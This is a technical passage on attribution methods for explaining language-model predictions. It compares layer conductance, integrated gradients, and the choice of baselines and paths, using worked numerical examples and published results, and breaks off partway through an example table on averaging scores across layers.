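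Suppose "empower" is split into "em", which scores 0.3, and "power", which scores 0.5, while the single-token word "help" scores 0.6. The sum gives "empower" 0.8, which ranks it above "help". The mean (0.4) and the maximum (0.5) both rank it below. For integrated gradients and conductance, the sum has a mathematical justification. The pieces move along the same path from the baseline, so treating them as one larger input gives exactly the sum of their scores. But rare words tend to have more pieces, which gives them more chances to accumulate credit. A mean removes this advantage, but it halves the score of a two-piece word when only one piece contributed.

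The same choice comes up for longer units. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) averages token scores within sentences, so a long sentence with one decisive word can score below a short sentence with a mildly useful word.

Some tokens don't fit inside a single word. *ABLE* (2026), which compares models with different tokenizers, spreads each token's score evenly over its characters and then adds up the characters' scores in each word. It adds the score of a space to the word before it so that no credit is lost. Many models also put a special marker at the start of the text, which can have a substantial score. If a list of words leaves out the marker, the listed scores no longer add up to the change in the output.

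### Positions and words

Take a prompt of two words, with one number standing for each word's embedding. Call these numbers $x_1$ and $x_2$. A layer produces one hidden number at each position:

$$h_1 = x_1, \qquad h_2 = x_2 + 3x_1, \qquad F = h_2$$

The layer has copied information from the first word to the second position, as attention does, and the output depends only on the second position. Let both inputs be 1 and the baseline be 0. In terms of the words, the output is $x_2 + 3x_1$, so integrated gradients gives the first word 3 and the second word 1. Conductance depends on how the output responds to the hidden numbers. The output doesn't respond to $h_1$, so the first position gets 0. It rises one for one with $h_2$, which goes from 0 to 4, so the second position gets 4.

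Both sets of scores add up to 4, and neither contains a mistake. They answer different questions, as the full table of conductances shows:

| | Through position 1 | Through position 2 | Total for the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| From word 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| From word 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total for the position | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Layer conductance returns the totals in the bottom row. Labeling them with the words at the two positions would suggest that the first word did nothing, although it accounts for three quarters of the output. The same thing happens in the France prompt when attention carries information from "France" to the position of "is". From that layer on, credit for "France" appears at that position.

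At the embeddings, before any attention, each position holds only its own token, so the two kinds of score agree. In the example, the scores are 3 and 1 at the embeddings, but one layer later the position scores are 0 and 4. Position scores can therefore change a great deal from layer to layer while the words' contributions stay the same.

Captum's `NeuronConductance` keeps the inputs separate, so it recovers the missing column. It returns 3 for the first word and 1 for the second at $h_2$, and 0 for both words at $h_1$.

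This takes a lot of computation because each call handles a single unit. According to the documentation, users should not combine several units into one, since the method needs the gradient of the output with respect to the unit itself. For the France prompt, one layer of GPT-2 would take 768 calls per position, or 3,840 in total. At the default of 50 steps per call, the software would process 192,000 points, compared with 51 for layer conductance. The method of Lundstrom and colleagues, which slightly changes one group of inputs at a time, would take much less computation here. With each word's embedding as a group, it would need about 250 extra runs of the model for the five words.

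But researchers who only want to know which words mattered can get the right-hand column from one ordinary run of integrated gradients. The full table is worth computing only for questions about the route a word's influence takes through the model, such as whether the influence of "France" had already reached the last position by layer six.

### How far tokens mix

A position's label becomes more misleading as more mixing takes place. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) made an early measurement of this mixing in BERT. They took the gradient of each hidden state with respect to each input token and divided its size by the total over all tokens, which gave every token a share of every hidden state. They used 408 examples averaging 58 tokens.

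After the first layer, the token at a hidden state's own position contributed a median share of 30.6% to that state. This share fell to 14.4% after layer six and 10.7% after the last of the twelve layers. The last figure is still about six times an equal share among 58 tokens. In the first three layers, the position's own token was always the largest single contributor, but another token contributed most in 18% of cases by the sixth layer and in 30% in the last two layers.

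Brunner and colleagues also tried to identify the word each hidden state had started from. A simple linear method did this correctly for 93% of tokens in the last layer. A hidden state can thus remain recognisable as the one above "France" even when most of its content comes from elsewhere, so being able to identify the word doesn't justify giving it the hidden state's whole score.

These percentages are more useful as history than as a guide to current models. In BERT, unlike in GPT-like models, every position can use words to its right as well as its left. The size of a gradient also doesn't account for saturation or direction, and the percentages cover everything in a hidden state, including information that never affects the prediction.

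*DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) works on newer models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen2, and instead splits each hidden state into one component per input token. At the embeddings, the state above "France" has a nonzero component only for "France". The method then runs the components through the network with the attention weights held at their actual values, so attention copies each component in the same proportions as the full hidden state. Inside an MLP, it divides each neuron's output among the tokens according to how strongly their components match the neuron's input weights. The components always add up to the original hidden state, and at the end they divide the entire logit among the tokens.

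For "The capital of France is", with "Paris" as the target, Hong and colleagues report scores of 8.94 for "capital", 5.06 for "France" and about 1 each for "The", "of" and "is". Layer conductance in the last layer would hide the contributions of "capital" and "France", because it assigns the whole score to the position above "is". When Hong and colleagues ran integrated gradients, it gave 0.84 of the credit to "capital", 0.14 to "of" and none to "France". Tracing credit back to words therefore removes one source of error, but the methods for doing so can still disagree sharply.

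*DePass* has arbitrary parts too. It holds the attention weights fixed, so a word gets credit for the content that attention moved but not for directing attention. Its rule for dividing a neuron's output is a heuristic. In one test on factual prompts, masking the 10% of tokens ranked highest under this rule cut the probability of the correct answer by 80.8%, compared with 59.4% under a plain linear division. The rule also makes a word's score differ from the sum of its pieces' scores. "Catal" and "onia" score 6.16 and 1.27, which add up to 7.43, but "Catalonia" scores 6.38 when the method treats it as one component from the start.

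### Positional bias in four models

Rahimi and colleagues aimed to measure how much a token's position affects its score, regardless of what the token is. They tested four models. GPT-2 and GPT-Neo-2.7B learn a vector for each position, while Phi-2 and Llama-3-8B encode position by rotating vectors inside attention. They used eight texts of 310 to 957 words: two spoken stories, three Wikipedia articles and three scientific abstracts. A ninth text contained the words of one story in random order.

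They moved a ten-word window along each text one word at a time and dropped the words near the ends, so that every remaining word appeared once at each of the ten positions. For every window and layer, they computed rescaled word scores as described above. They then averaged over all the words to get a profile of ten numbers for each layer, one per position. Because each position held the same words, vocabulary couldn't explain the differences between positions.

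The profiles for different texts correlated above 0.99, and the scrambled story followed the same pattern. To summarise the profiles, Rahimi and colleagues calculated the share of the score in the last two positions, which would be 0.2 if all ten counted equally. This share was about 0.3 to 0.4 in early layers and rose with depth in all four models, until nearly all of the score was at the position immediately before the prediction. The share in the first two positions was highest in early layers, exceeding 0.25 in Llama-3 and GPT-Neo, and then declined. In Phi-2 it was low throughout.

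In the last layer, only the last position's final hidden state feeds into the next token's logit, so the gradient with respect to every other position is exactly zero and the last position gets the whole score. An untrained network with random weights would show the same peak. Rahimi and colleagues write that the final layer "assigns all importance to the immediately preceding token". The whole score does go to that token's position, but it is wrong to credit it all to the word itself, because the hidden state there can by then hold information from all ten words.

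The architecture also pushes the profile toward the last position in earlier layers, though it doesn't fix it there. The later the layer, the fewer attention steps remain to carry information from earlier positions to the last one. In the two-word example, the last position's share rises from 25% to 100% across a single layer, although the first word contributes three quarters of the output throughout. A rising share in the last position is therefore expected if the model is simply collecting information there, and isn't evidence that deeper layers give more weight to recent words.

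The early layers are more informative about words because less mixing has happened. A share of 0.3 to 0.4 for the last two words, instead of 0.2, suggests a moderate preference for recent words. The depth at which the rest of the credit moves to the end shows when the model gathers the information it uses. It is not certain which vectors these scores describe. The formula in the positional-bias study uses hidden states, but Rahimi and colleagues say in their brain study that they follow the same procedure and compute conductance over the MLPs. If the original scores also came from MLPs, they leave out whatever bypassed those blocks, and even the first layer's scores need not match integrated gradients. The peak in the last layer is unavoidable in either case, and it explains at least part of the brain study's finding that positional information dominates the final layer's attribution.

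The correlations above 0.99 are less impressive than they look, because a single tall peak can produce them. Suppose the first nine positions in one text score 0.02, 0.04, 0.02, 0.04 and so on, and the tenth scores 0.74. In another text, the first nine score 0.04, 0.02, 0.04, 0.02 and so on, and the tenth scores 0.72. The earlier positions that score higher in one text score lower in the other, yet the two profiles correlate at 0.996. A correlation that high is stronger evidence of similarity in early layers, where the peak is lower. Even there, it describes averages over hundreds of words, and individual prompts may differ widely.

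The average profile stays stable when the text is scrambled, so it doesn't depend on meaningful word order. Rahimi and colleagues take this stability as evidence that the patterns don't come from their particular method, but a pattern produced by the method would also survive scrambling, which changes only the text. Checking the method would require comparing the profile with another measure, such as ablation at each position.

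They also compared content words, such as nouns and verbs, with function words, such as "the" and "of". Function words had a larger share of their score in the last two positions across most layers, and content words had a larger share in the first two. When tested against 1,000 random reshufflings of the word labels, both differences were statistically significant in the same direction in all four models, over much of their depth. The differences disappeared in the last layer because one position receives the entire score there.

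Rahimi and colleagues suggest that function words matter most just before the prediction, while content words support the use of wider context. That is plausible, but their percentages are shares of each group's own total, so they don't show which group scores higher near the prediction. Suppose function words scored 2 in the last two positions and 2 elsewhere, while content words scored 10 and 20. The share in the last two positions would be 50% for function words and 33% for content words, yet content words would score five times as high there. Also, when "of" is the last word, the score at its position includes the influence of earlier words that attention has brought there.

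The main patterns reappeared with a window of 50 words on two stories and the scrambled text, along with a deeper dip in the middle. Word types now differed only in early layers. The word-type comparison didn't include Llama-3 because its files weren't available in time.

Rahimi and colleagues acknowledge that their study covers only short contexts and four models with full attention to all earlier tokens. Longer contexts would require a lot of computation, since every window and layer needs its own passes through the network. The method would need to be adapted for models that restrict attention to nearby tokens, because the restriction changes which positions a layer can use. They also describe conductance as an approximation that other attribution methods could complement, and note that content and function words are broad categories.

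### Choosing the output to explain

Every score in the pipeline depends on which output the analyst picks. Hong and colleagues scored the France prompt for two possible next words, "Paris" and "known" (as in "The capital of France is known for..."). Their method divides each logit among the tokens in the same run of the model, so subtracting one set of scores from the other shows what favoured "Paris" over "known":

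| Token | Target "Paris" | Target "known" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-of-text marker | −0.30 | 0.09 | −0.39 |
| The | 1.20 | 1.91 | −0.71 |
| capital | 8.94 | 6.00 | 2.94 |
| of | 1.02 | 1.41 | −0.39 |
| France | 5.06 | 1.80 | 3.26 |
| is | 1.20 | 1.41 | −0.21 |

"Capital" has the highest score for both "Paris" and "known", but "France" did slightly more to favour "Paris" over "known". *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) uses this kind of contrast for all six of its attribution methods. For integrated gradients and conductance with signed sums, subtracting one word's scores from the other's gives the same result as explaining the difference between the two logits. This isn't true with norms, so the logits have to be subtracted before the scores are computed.

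Explaining a logit can also give a different answer from explaining a probability. A word that raises every logit by 2 scores 2 when the target is the logit of "Paris", but 0 when the target is the log probability, because "Paris" hasn't become any more likely. Some studies of classifiers use the loss, which measures how far the model's output is from the correct label. When the model is wrong, explaining the loss means explaining a different answer from the top prediction. The signs also reverse under the usual definition, because a word that helps the correct answer lowers the loss.

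Answers of several tokens need a further decision. Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, use the log probability of the whole answer, which is a sum over its tokens $t_1, \dots, t_K$:

$$\log P(t_1, \dots, t_K \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log P(t_k \mid \text{prompt}, t_1, \dots, t_{k-1})$$

Each answer token can have its own scores, which makes a table with a row for every answer token and a column for every prompt token. The score for the whole answer adds up the rows. Their example prompt describes Dave, a lawyer in Palm Coast, Florida, and the answer lists his interests as golf, hiking and cooking. The scores below are Shapley values, with the sum of the three added in the last column:

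| Part of the prompt | Golfing | Hiking | Cooking | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dave | 0.47 | −0.26 | −0.45 | −0.25 |
| Palm Coast | 1.08 | −0.88 | −0.27 | −0.07 |
| FL | 0.61 | −0.36 | −0.35 | −0.11 |
| lawyer | 0.76 | −0.20 | 0.03 | 0.59 |
| His | 0.22 | −0.07 | −0.26 | −0.10 |

"Palm Coast" has the largest effect on both golfing and hiking, but its two effects nearly cancel when summed, and only "lawyer" stands out in the total. Scoring just the first token of an answer avoids this cancellation but explains less. If the answer is "empower" and its first token is "em", the scores show only what favoured a word beginning with "em", which could also have been "embark".

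Captum's tool for gradient-based scores on generated text explains only log probabilities and doesn't support `LayerConductance`. Researchers who want conductance for a longer answer have to write their own code, and copying the tool's approach can give misleading scores in deeper layers. To score the second answer token, the tool adds the first answer token to the input, computes the scores and then discards those at the added position. Discarding them is harmless for integrated gradients at the embeddings, because the added token is the same in the baseline run and the real one. After the last layer, the added position is the only one that can affect the prediction, so discarding its scores would leave every prompt token with a score of zero.

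## How the starting point and the path change the scores

Layer conductance compares the model's output for a prompt with its output for a baseline, and adds up gradients along a path from the baseline to the prompt. By default, Captum uses all-zero embeddings as the baseline and a straight line as the path. Other choices can change the size of the scores and the ranking of the words.

### What each baseline compares the prompt with

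Bau Lab's notes list five baselines for language models: zero embeddings, padding tokens, mask tokens, an average embedding and random text. *FRInGe* (2026), a paper on integrated gradients, warns that the choice is "not a benign implementation detail", because different baselines can give qualitatively different explanations. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), which covers climate-like systems, treats an explicit baseline as a possible advantage because it makes clear what question the scores are used to answer.

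Sundararajan and colleagues recommended zero embeddings as the starting point for text. They argued that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, so a vector of length zero represents a completely unimportant word, even though it doesn't correspond to any real text. This argument is weaker for recent models, which rescale each vector before the first block processes it. Short and long embeddings that point in the same direction become almost identical after this rescaling.

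Padding tokens fill out short texts so that all texts in a batch have the same length. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) objects to using either padding or zeros as starting points for models that predict text from left to right, because such models never learned to treat them as missing information. That paper's own model is a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in masked tokens, so its mask embedding has a learned meaning. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses the end-of-sequence token for generative models and describes it as neutral, but that token carries information because it marks the end of a text. In some models, including the Qwen family, it also serves as the padding token.

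An average embedding avoids special tokens, but probably no word has that embedding. The geoscience paper raises the same concern about comparing a system with an average state that never occurs.

A real text is the most specific starting point. In their example about Dave from Palm Coast, Miglani and colleagues replace the city with Seattle, so the score measures the effect of Palm Coast compared with Seattle. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies grammar by pairing "The parents" with "The parent", which isolates the effect of the plural.

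A small example shows how much the baseline can matter. Let one number $c$ stand for the embedding of "capital" and another, $f$, for that of "France", and let the logit of "Paris" be

$$F = 2c + 4cf$$

Both numbers are 1 in the real prompt, so the output is 6. With the zero baseline, the gradient for $c$ is $2 + 4\alpha$ and the gradient for $f$ is $4\alpha$. Their averages are 4 and 2, which are the two words' scores. Changing only the baseline gives:

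| Baseline | $c'$ | $f'$ | Output at baseline | Score of "capital" | Score of "France" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero embeddings | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Average embedding | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| "The capital of Italy is" | 1 | −1 | −2 | 0 | 8 |

The scores in all three rows satisfy completeness. "Capital" ranks first when the path starts from zeros and second when it starts from the average embedding. It scores 0 when the path starts from the Italy prompt because the word appears in both texts, although the model's answer of "Paris" still depends on it.

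The Italy baseline is especially useful for layer conductance. Only "France" differs between the two prompts, so all the conductance in every layer comes from that word. The hidden states at "The", "capital" and "of" come before it, so they stay the same and score zero. All of the credit is at the position of "France" or "is", and comparing layers shows at which layer it moves from one to the other. This avoids the confusion between words and positions described earlier, though only for one word at a time and only in comparison with Italy. The two texts must also have the same number of tokens, which may not be true of "Seattle" and "Palm Coast".

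In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) tested four baselines on a version of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, that rates how strongly a text expresses the pursuit of goals. Each baseline kept the markers at the start and end of the text and replaced everything else with zeros, masks, padding or the mean embedding. They then removed the highest-scoring words, or kept only those, and measured how the rating changed. Over four collections of tweets, film reviews and personal stories, the baselines performed almost equally well. The mask was consistently the worst, by a small but statistically significant margin. Although RoBERTa was trained on texts containing masks, a text made entirely of them may still have been unusual input.

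The mask passed the completeness check with the smallest numerical error of the four, but it wasn't the best baseline. Aghababaei and colleagues chose zeros, partly because the model's output for them was usually closest to zero. Their result is reassuring about average performance, but two baselines can do equally well on such tests and still give individual words different scores. Image models can be more sensitive to the baseline. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), integrated gradients scored 0.16 on a quality measure with a black image as the baseline and 0.30 with a blurred copy of the input.

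### Points that correspond to no text

A model's vocabulary is a finite list of embeddings. The point halfway between "France" and a zero vector is not the embedding of any token, and neither is the point halfway between "France" and "Italy". The path usually changes all the words together, so at $\alpha = 0.5$ on the path from zero, the model receives five half-strength vectors that no prompt could produce. The model was never trained on such inputs, but the gradients there have the same weight in the score as those at the real prompt.

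Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, measured how far such points are from real words. They averaged the distance from each point on a word's path to the nearest embedding in the vocabulary. On a set of film reviews, the average for straight paths was 0.34 in DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, and 0.67 in RoBERTa.

*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) examined gradients along the path in Llama 3.2. In one prompt, the size of the gradient at the real input identified "Columbia" as the main reason for predicting that a person was "liberal". Integrated gradients from a zero baseline gave much more credit to the first tokens in the prompt and obscured "Columbia". About 1% of the way along the path, almost all of the gradient was on early tokens, and its size fell roughly exponentially with token position. The gradients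 at that point were also large, so they dominated the total. At intermediate points, function words such as "and" often ranked highest.

Liu and colleagues attribute the pattern near the start to attention sinks, usually early tokens that attract a lot of attention whatever they mean. This is plausible, but the detailed evidence comes from a single prompt, and "Columbia" counts as the right answer only because a reader would expect it. In their wider tests on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, integrating along the path often did worse than a single gradient times the input, made almost no difference for Qwen, and did better for one Gemma model on translation. *GrAInS* (2025), which uses attribution to steer models, found integrated gradients the most reliable of three gradient methods.

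Neither Liu and colleagues nor Aghababaei and colleagues tested layer conductance, but with a zero baseline it follows the same input path they studied. In Rahimi and colleagues' study of positional bias, the first two words of a window received more than a quarter of the score in the early layers of Llama-3 and GPT-Neo. If the study used Captum's default baseline of zero, attention sinks near the start of the path could have produced some of that preference. Repeating the analysis with a real text as the baseline would help show how much of the preference comes from the choice of baseline.

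### Normalisation makes the path uneven

Most recent models rescale each vector before a block reads it. Llama models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its root mean square. Leaving out a learned scale for each entry, the formula is

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x)_i = \frac{x_i}{\sqrt{m + \varepsilon}}$$

where $m$ is the mean of the squared entries and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. On a straight line from zero, the vector at point $\alpha$ is $\alpha x$ and its mean square is $\alpha^2 m$. The root mean square of the normalised vector is therefore

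$$s(\alpha) = \frac{\alpha\sqrt{m}}{\sqrt{\alpha^2 m + \varepsilon}}$$

For illustration, take $m = 0.0004$ and $\varepsilon = 0.00001$:

| Distance along the path | Size of the normalised vector, as a share of its final size |
|---|---|
| 5% | 31% |
| 10% | 54% |
| 16% | 72% |
| 20% | 79% |
| 50% | 97% |
| 100% | 100% |

The embedding grows at a constant rate, but the vector that the first block receives grows mostly near the start. By the halfway point, that vector is nearly the same as it is for the real prompt. The inputs near the start, where most of the change happens, are also the least natural.

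Integrated gradients can measure the change in output badly when its steps are evenly spaced. Suppose the output is the size of the normalised vector. With ten steps, using the gradient at the end of each step gives 68% of the actual change, and using the gradient at the start gives 132%. With fifty steps, the figures are 94% and 106%.

Conductance behaves a little differently because it records how much each hidden unit changed in each step. It would be exact for this simple output if computed on the normalised vector. But in a real network the gradient also changes as the vector grows, and a ten-step sum would apply a single gradient to the first 54% of that growth. Captum's default spacing helps somewhat because it puts 13 of its 51 points in the first 16% of the path, compared with 9 for even spacing.

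Normalisation may also explain part of what Liu and colleagues saw. The gradient through RMSNorm contains the factor $1/\sqrt{\alpha^2 m + \varepsilon}$, which is 6.4 times as large at the start of this path as at the end. This factor would make gradients near the start of the path large in general, but it wouldn't explain why they favour early tokens.

These numbers depend on the model. Llama 3's published settings use $\varepsilon = 0.00001$. A mean square of 0.0004 corresponds to entries of about 0.02, a common scale for a model's initial weights, but trained embeddings vary between words and models. With the $\varepsilon$ of 0.000001 that some models use, the vector would reach 71% of its final size after 5% of the path. The calculation doesn't apply to GPT-2 if only the word embeddings start at zero, because GPT-2 adds a position vector to each word embedding before the first normalisation.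 An analyst can measure the real embeddings, recompute the table, and add steps near the start until the individual scores stop changing much.

### Other paths and shortcuts

**Layer integrated gradients** moves the straight line from the embeddings to the hidden layer. Let $h$ be all the values in the layer and $y$ one of its units. The method runs the model on the baseline and on the prompt, and then feeds the upper layers a series of blends of the two results:

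$$\text{LayerIG}^{y} = \big(y(x) - y(x')\big)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\Big|_{h(x') + \alpha(h(x) - h(x'))}\, d\alpha$$

At the embedding layer, this method is ordinary integrated gradients. Deeper in the model, it follows a straight line between the two hidden states, whereas conductance follows the curve that the hidden state traces as the input changes. The method still satisfies completeness, and it gives zero to a unit that has the same value at both ends, so no unit gets credit solely for what it did at intermediate inputs. But the blended hidden states may be impossible for any input to produce, and the scores needn't agree with those of the inputs, as the earlier example with $\sqrt{y_1}\,y_2$ showed.

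Arora and colleagues describe a version of this method as IG-activations and distinguish it from IG-inputs, which uses the same input path as conductance but averages the gradient first and multiplies by the unit's total change afterwards:

$$\text{IGinp}^{y} = \big(y(x) - y(x')\big)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial y}\, d\alpha$$

Conductance and IG-inputs agree if the unit changes at a steady rate. If it doesn't, IG-inputs loses completeness. For example, if $y = x^2$, $F = y^2$ and $x$ goes from 0 to 1, the output rises by 1. Conductance gives $y$ a score of 1, but IG-inputs gives it 2/3. Normalisation makes steady change unlikely near a zero baseline. In the illustration, 72% of the growth happens in a stretch that gets only 16% of the weight. Arora and colleagues call conductance "arguably the most principled application of IG to internals" and regret that recent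 benchmarks don't use it.

**Discretized integrated gradients**, from Sanyal and Ren, bends the path so that it passes near real words. It starts at the real word and works back toward the baseline in two repeated operations. It first picks an anchor word from the nearest neighbours of the current word. Any coordinate of the anchor that doesn't lie between the word and the baseline is then replaced by a value slightly closer to the baseline than the word's own. With a word at $(4, 2)$, a baseline at $(0, 0)$, an anchor at $(3, 5)$ and ten steps, the 3 stays, but the 5 becomes 1.8, so the path goes through $(3, 1.8)$. The search continues from the anchor. The score for coordinate $i$ adds up gradients multiplied by the uneven steps:

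$$\text{DIG}_i(x) \approx \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F(x^k)}{\partial x_i}\,\big(x_i^{k+1} - x_i^k\big)$$

Sanyal and Ren's adjusted points reduced the average distance to the nearest word from 0.34 to 0.23 in DistilBERT and from 0.67 to between 0.44 and 0.46 in RoBERTa, but the points still aren't words. Sanyal and Ren say the sum needs a path that never doubles back. Completeness also holds for paths that do, so they could have used the anchors themselves, although large jumps between anchors would have made the sum less accurate.

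A sentence can be unnatural even when each part of it is close to a real word. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026), a paper on genetic data, notes that coordinates with valid values can still form a combination that nobody has observed. Enguehard's *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) objects that, in text, the anchors may form a sentence with a different meaning, and proposes changing one word at a time.

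**Sequential integrated gradients** keeps the rest of the sentence fixed while one word moves from a mask token to its real embedding. If $\bar{x}^{w}$ is the prompt with word $w$ masked, the score of coordinate $j$ in that word is

$$\text{SIG}_{w,j} = \big(x_{w,j} - \bar{x}^{w}_{w,j}\big)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(\bar{x}^{w} + \alpha(x - \bar{x}^{w})\big)}{\partial x_{w,j}}\, d\alpha$$

The other words keep their original values, but the scores no longer add up to a single total for the sentence. Because only one word moves, completeness applies to that word alone, and its coordinates' scores add up to $F(x) - F(\bar{x}^{w})$. This is the change in output from masking the word, which is simpler to get by running the model again with the word masked. The integration is worthwhile only if the analyst needs the separate coordinates or combines them in some way other than a signed sum.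 On texts of up to about ten tokens, Aghababaei and colleagues found that the sequential method took 4.7 seconds per text, compared with 0.45 for integrated gradients, and improved only one of their two measures.

**Expected gradients** averages integrated gradients over baselines drawn from a distribution $D$:

$$\text{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\big[\text{IG}_i(x; x')\big]$$

The scores add up to $F(x)$ minus the average output for the baselines, as Lundstrom and colleagues set out. In the "capital" and "France" example, averaging over the three baselines gives scores of 2 and 4.33, which add up to 6.33, or 6 minus the average baseline output of −0.33. No single baseline determines the result, but the analyst still has to choose the distribution, and comparing the input with random country names tests something different from comparing it with random words. The average also doesn't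 show how much the scores differ between baselines, which is worth reporting separately.

**Attribution patching** drops the path and uses one gradient. Researchers developed it as a quick estimate of activation patching, in which they copy a hidden value from one run of the model into another and measure the change in output. The estimate is

$$\text{AP}^{y} = \big(y(x) - y(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial y}$$

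Using the gradient at a single point, instead of along the whole path, loses completeness and brings back the saturation problem. In the earlier saturation example, the output rises by 1, but the estimate is 0 with the gradient at the real input and 2 with the gradient at the baseline.

Arora and colleagues instead use RelP, which changes the gradient calculation. RelP treats the attention weights, the divisor in RMSNorm and part of each MLP's nonlinear function as constants, and it halves gradients where two quantities multiply. Together, these changes preserve completeness without integration. In almost all of their settings, RelP found smaller or more accurate sets of units than ten-step IG-activations. Like *DePass*, RelP assigns no credit to the parts it treats as constants, which is a limitation of both methods.

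The amount of computation each method needs depends on the number of steps $n$, words $w$ and baselines $b$. The last column assumes 50 steps, five words of one token each and 20 baselines.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Backward passes in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer conductance | $n + 1$ | $n$ | 50 |
| Layer integrated gradients | $n + 2$ | $n$ | 50 |
| IG-inputs | $n + 1$ | $n$ | 50 |
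| Discretized integrated gradients | $n$, plus a search for neighbours | $n$ | 50 |
| Sequential integrated gradients | $wn$ | $wn$ | 250 |
| Expected gradients | $bn$ | $bn$ | 1,000 |
| Attribution patching | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| RelP | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Most of the computation in layer integrated gradients happens in the upper layers, so its passes are shorter. Expected gradients can also draw a new baseline and a new point on the path for each pass. This requires far fewer passes but gives noisier scores.

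### Whether the axioms single out a straight line

With so many possible paths, a proof that only one is acceptable would settle a lot. Sundararajan and colleagues offered an argument of this kind. They held that path methods, which accumulate gradients along some route from the baseline to the input, are the only ones that satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness.
- Linearity: the scores for a weighted sum of two networks are the weighted sums of their scores.
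- Dummy: an input that never affects the output scores zero.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same scores.

Sundararajan and colleagues then proved that the straight line is the only single path that also treats symmetric inputs equally. Two inputs are symmetric if swapping them never changes the output, and they should get the same score when they have the same starting and final values. If a path changes one input before the other for part of the way, the proof uses a symmetric function that changes only during that part, so the two inputs get unequal credit. They acknowledged that methods that average over several paths, such as Shapley–Shubik, can also satisfy the axioms.

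Lundstrom and colleagues showed that the claim about path methods is false as stated. The claim relies on a 2004 theorem by the economist Eric Friedman about sharing the cost of a project, which assumes that more demand never lowers the cost and that nobody pays a negative share. Neural networks need not meet these conditions, since a word can lower a logit. Without the conditions, a path that doubles back also satisfies the four axioms. Such a path can give an input a negative score even when the output never falls as the inputs move toward their real values, which no average of paths that only move forward can do.

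They fixed this by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. If moving any input from its baseline value toward its real value never lowers the output, no input may get a negative score. Using this axiom in place of implementation invariance, they proved that for smooth functions the acceptable methods are exactly the averages of paths that never double back. They extended the result to networks with ReLU and similar functions under some conditions.

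Lundstrom and colleagues cite Lerma and Lucas (2021), who found other single paths that satisfy all the original axioms and are easy to compute. The symmetry condition allows these paths because it constrains only inputs with the same starting and final values. Take $F = x_1 x_2$, with a baseline of $(0, 0)$ and final values of $(1, 3)$. The straight line gives each input a score of 1.5. If both inputs instead rise together to 1, and $x_2$ then continues alone to 3, the scores are 0.5 and 2.5. If the final values were equal, the inputs would rise together the whole way, so this method still treats symmetric inputs equally.

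Stronger axioms can rule out such alternatives. One proposal adds that changing an input's units shouldn't affect the scores, and that if the output depends only on the sum of the inputs, each input should get credit in proportion to its size. The proposal claimed that only the straight line satisfies its axioms. Lundstrom and colleagues found the same gap in this claim and showed that adding non-decreasing positivity closes it. Anyone who accepts all of these axioms must therefore use the straight line. But proportional credit is a view about how to share an output, and the axioms don't determine which baseline to use.

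The repaired theorem doesn't justify conductance for scoring hidden units, because the hidden path can double back. In the earlier example, moving the hidden units straight from their baseline values to their real values never lowers the output, yet conductance gives $-2/3$ to the unit that starts and ends at zero, which violates non-decreasing positivity. The argument for conductance is that it agrees with integrated gradients at the inputs. Layer integrated gradients satisfies the axiom within the hidden layer but lacks that agreement.

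## Averaging scores and choosing active terms by a threshold

Layer conductance gives every word in a prompt a score in every layer, so even a small study produces thousands of numbers. To get a short list, an analyst averages each word's scores and keeps the words whose average passes a cut-off, which are called "active" terms. The label doesn't mean that any neuron fired.

Suppose a word $w$ occurs $n_w$ times in a set of prompts, and let $c_{l,j}(w)$ be the score of its $j$th occurrence in layer $l$. With $L$ layers, the simplest average is

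$$S(w) = \frac{1}{n_w L}\sum_{j=1}^{n_w}\sum_{l=1}^{L} c_{l,j}(w)$$

and the word is active if $S(w)$ is above the cut-off $\tau$. Analysts can also remove the signs before averaging, average within each prompt or window first, leave out some layers, or calculate $\tau$ from the scores themselves.

There doesn't seem to be a standard rule for choosing a cut-off. Non-exhaustive searches of arXiv, PubMed, news and the wider web found no study that applies one to averaged layer conductance for words in a language model. In their brain study, Rahimi and colleagues average conductance for each word to compare layers, but they don't select any words. *Sequence-Only Prediction of Super-Enhancers in Human Cell Lines Using Transformer Models* uses layer conductance and integrated gradients on a language model for DNA. It rescales the scores so that the largest has a magnitude of 1,000 and displays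 them in shades of grey. Most of the evidence about cut-offs therefore comes from studies of other scores, especially integrated gradients.

Some papers instead use "active" to describe the size of an activation, which doesn't show how much a word contributed to the output. *Towards Explainability of SLMs by investigating Token Level Activation* (2026) labels "president" and "Canada" as high-activation tokens because of the size of their hidden states in layer 8. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) studies features, patterns that a second network extracts from hidden states, and counts a feature as active when its activation reaches 20% of its maximum.

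### Three words in four layers

A small example shows how much the average matters. Three words have these scores in four layers:

| Word | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Signed average | Average of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.35 |
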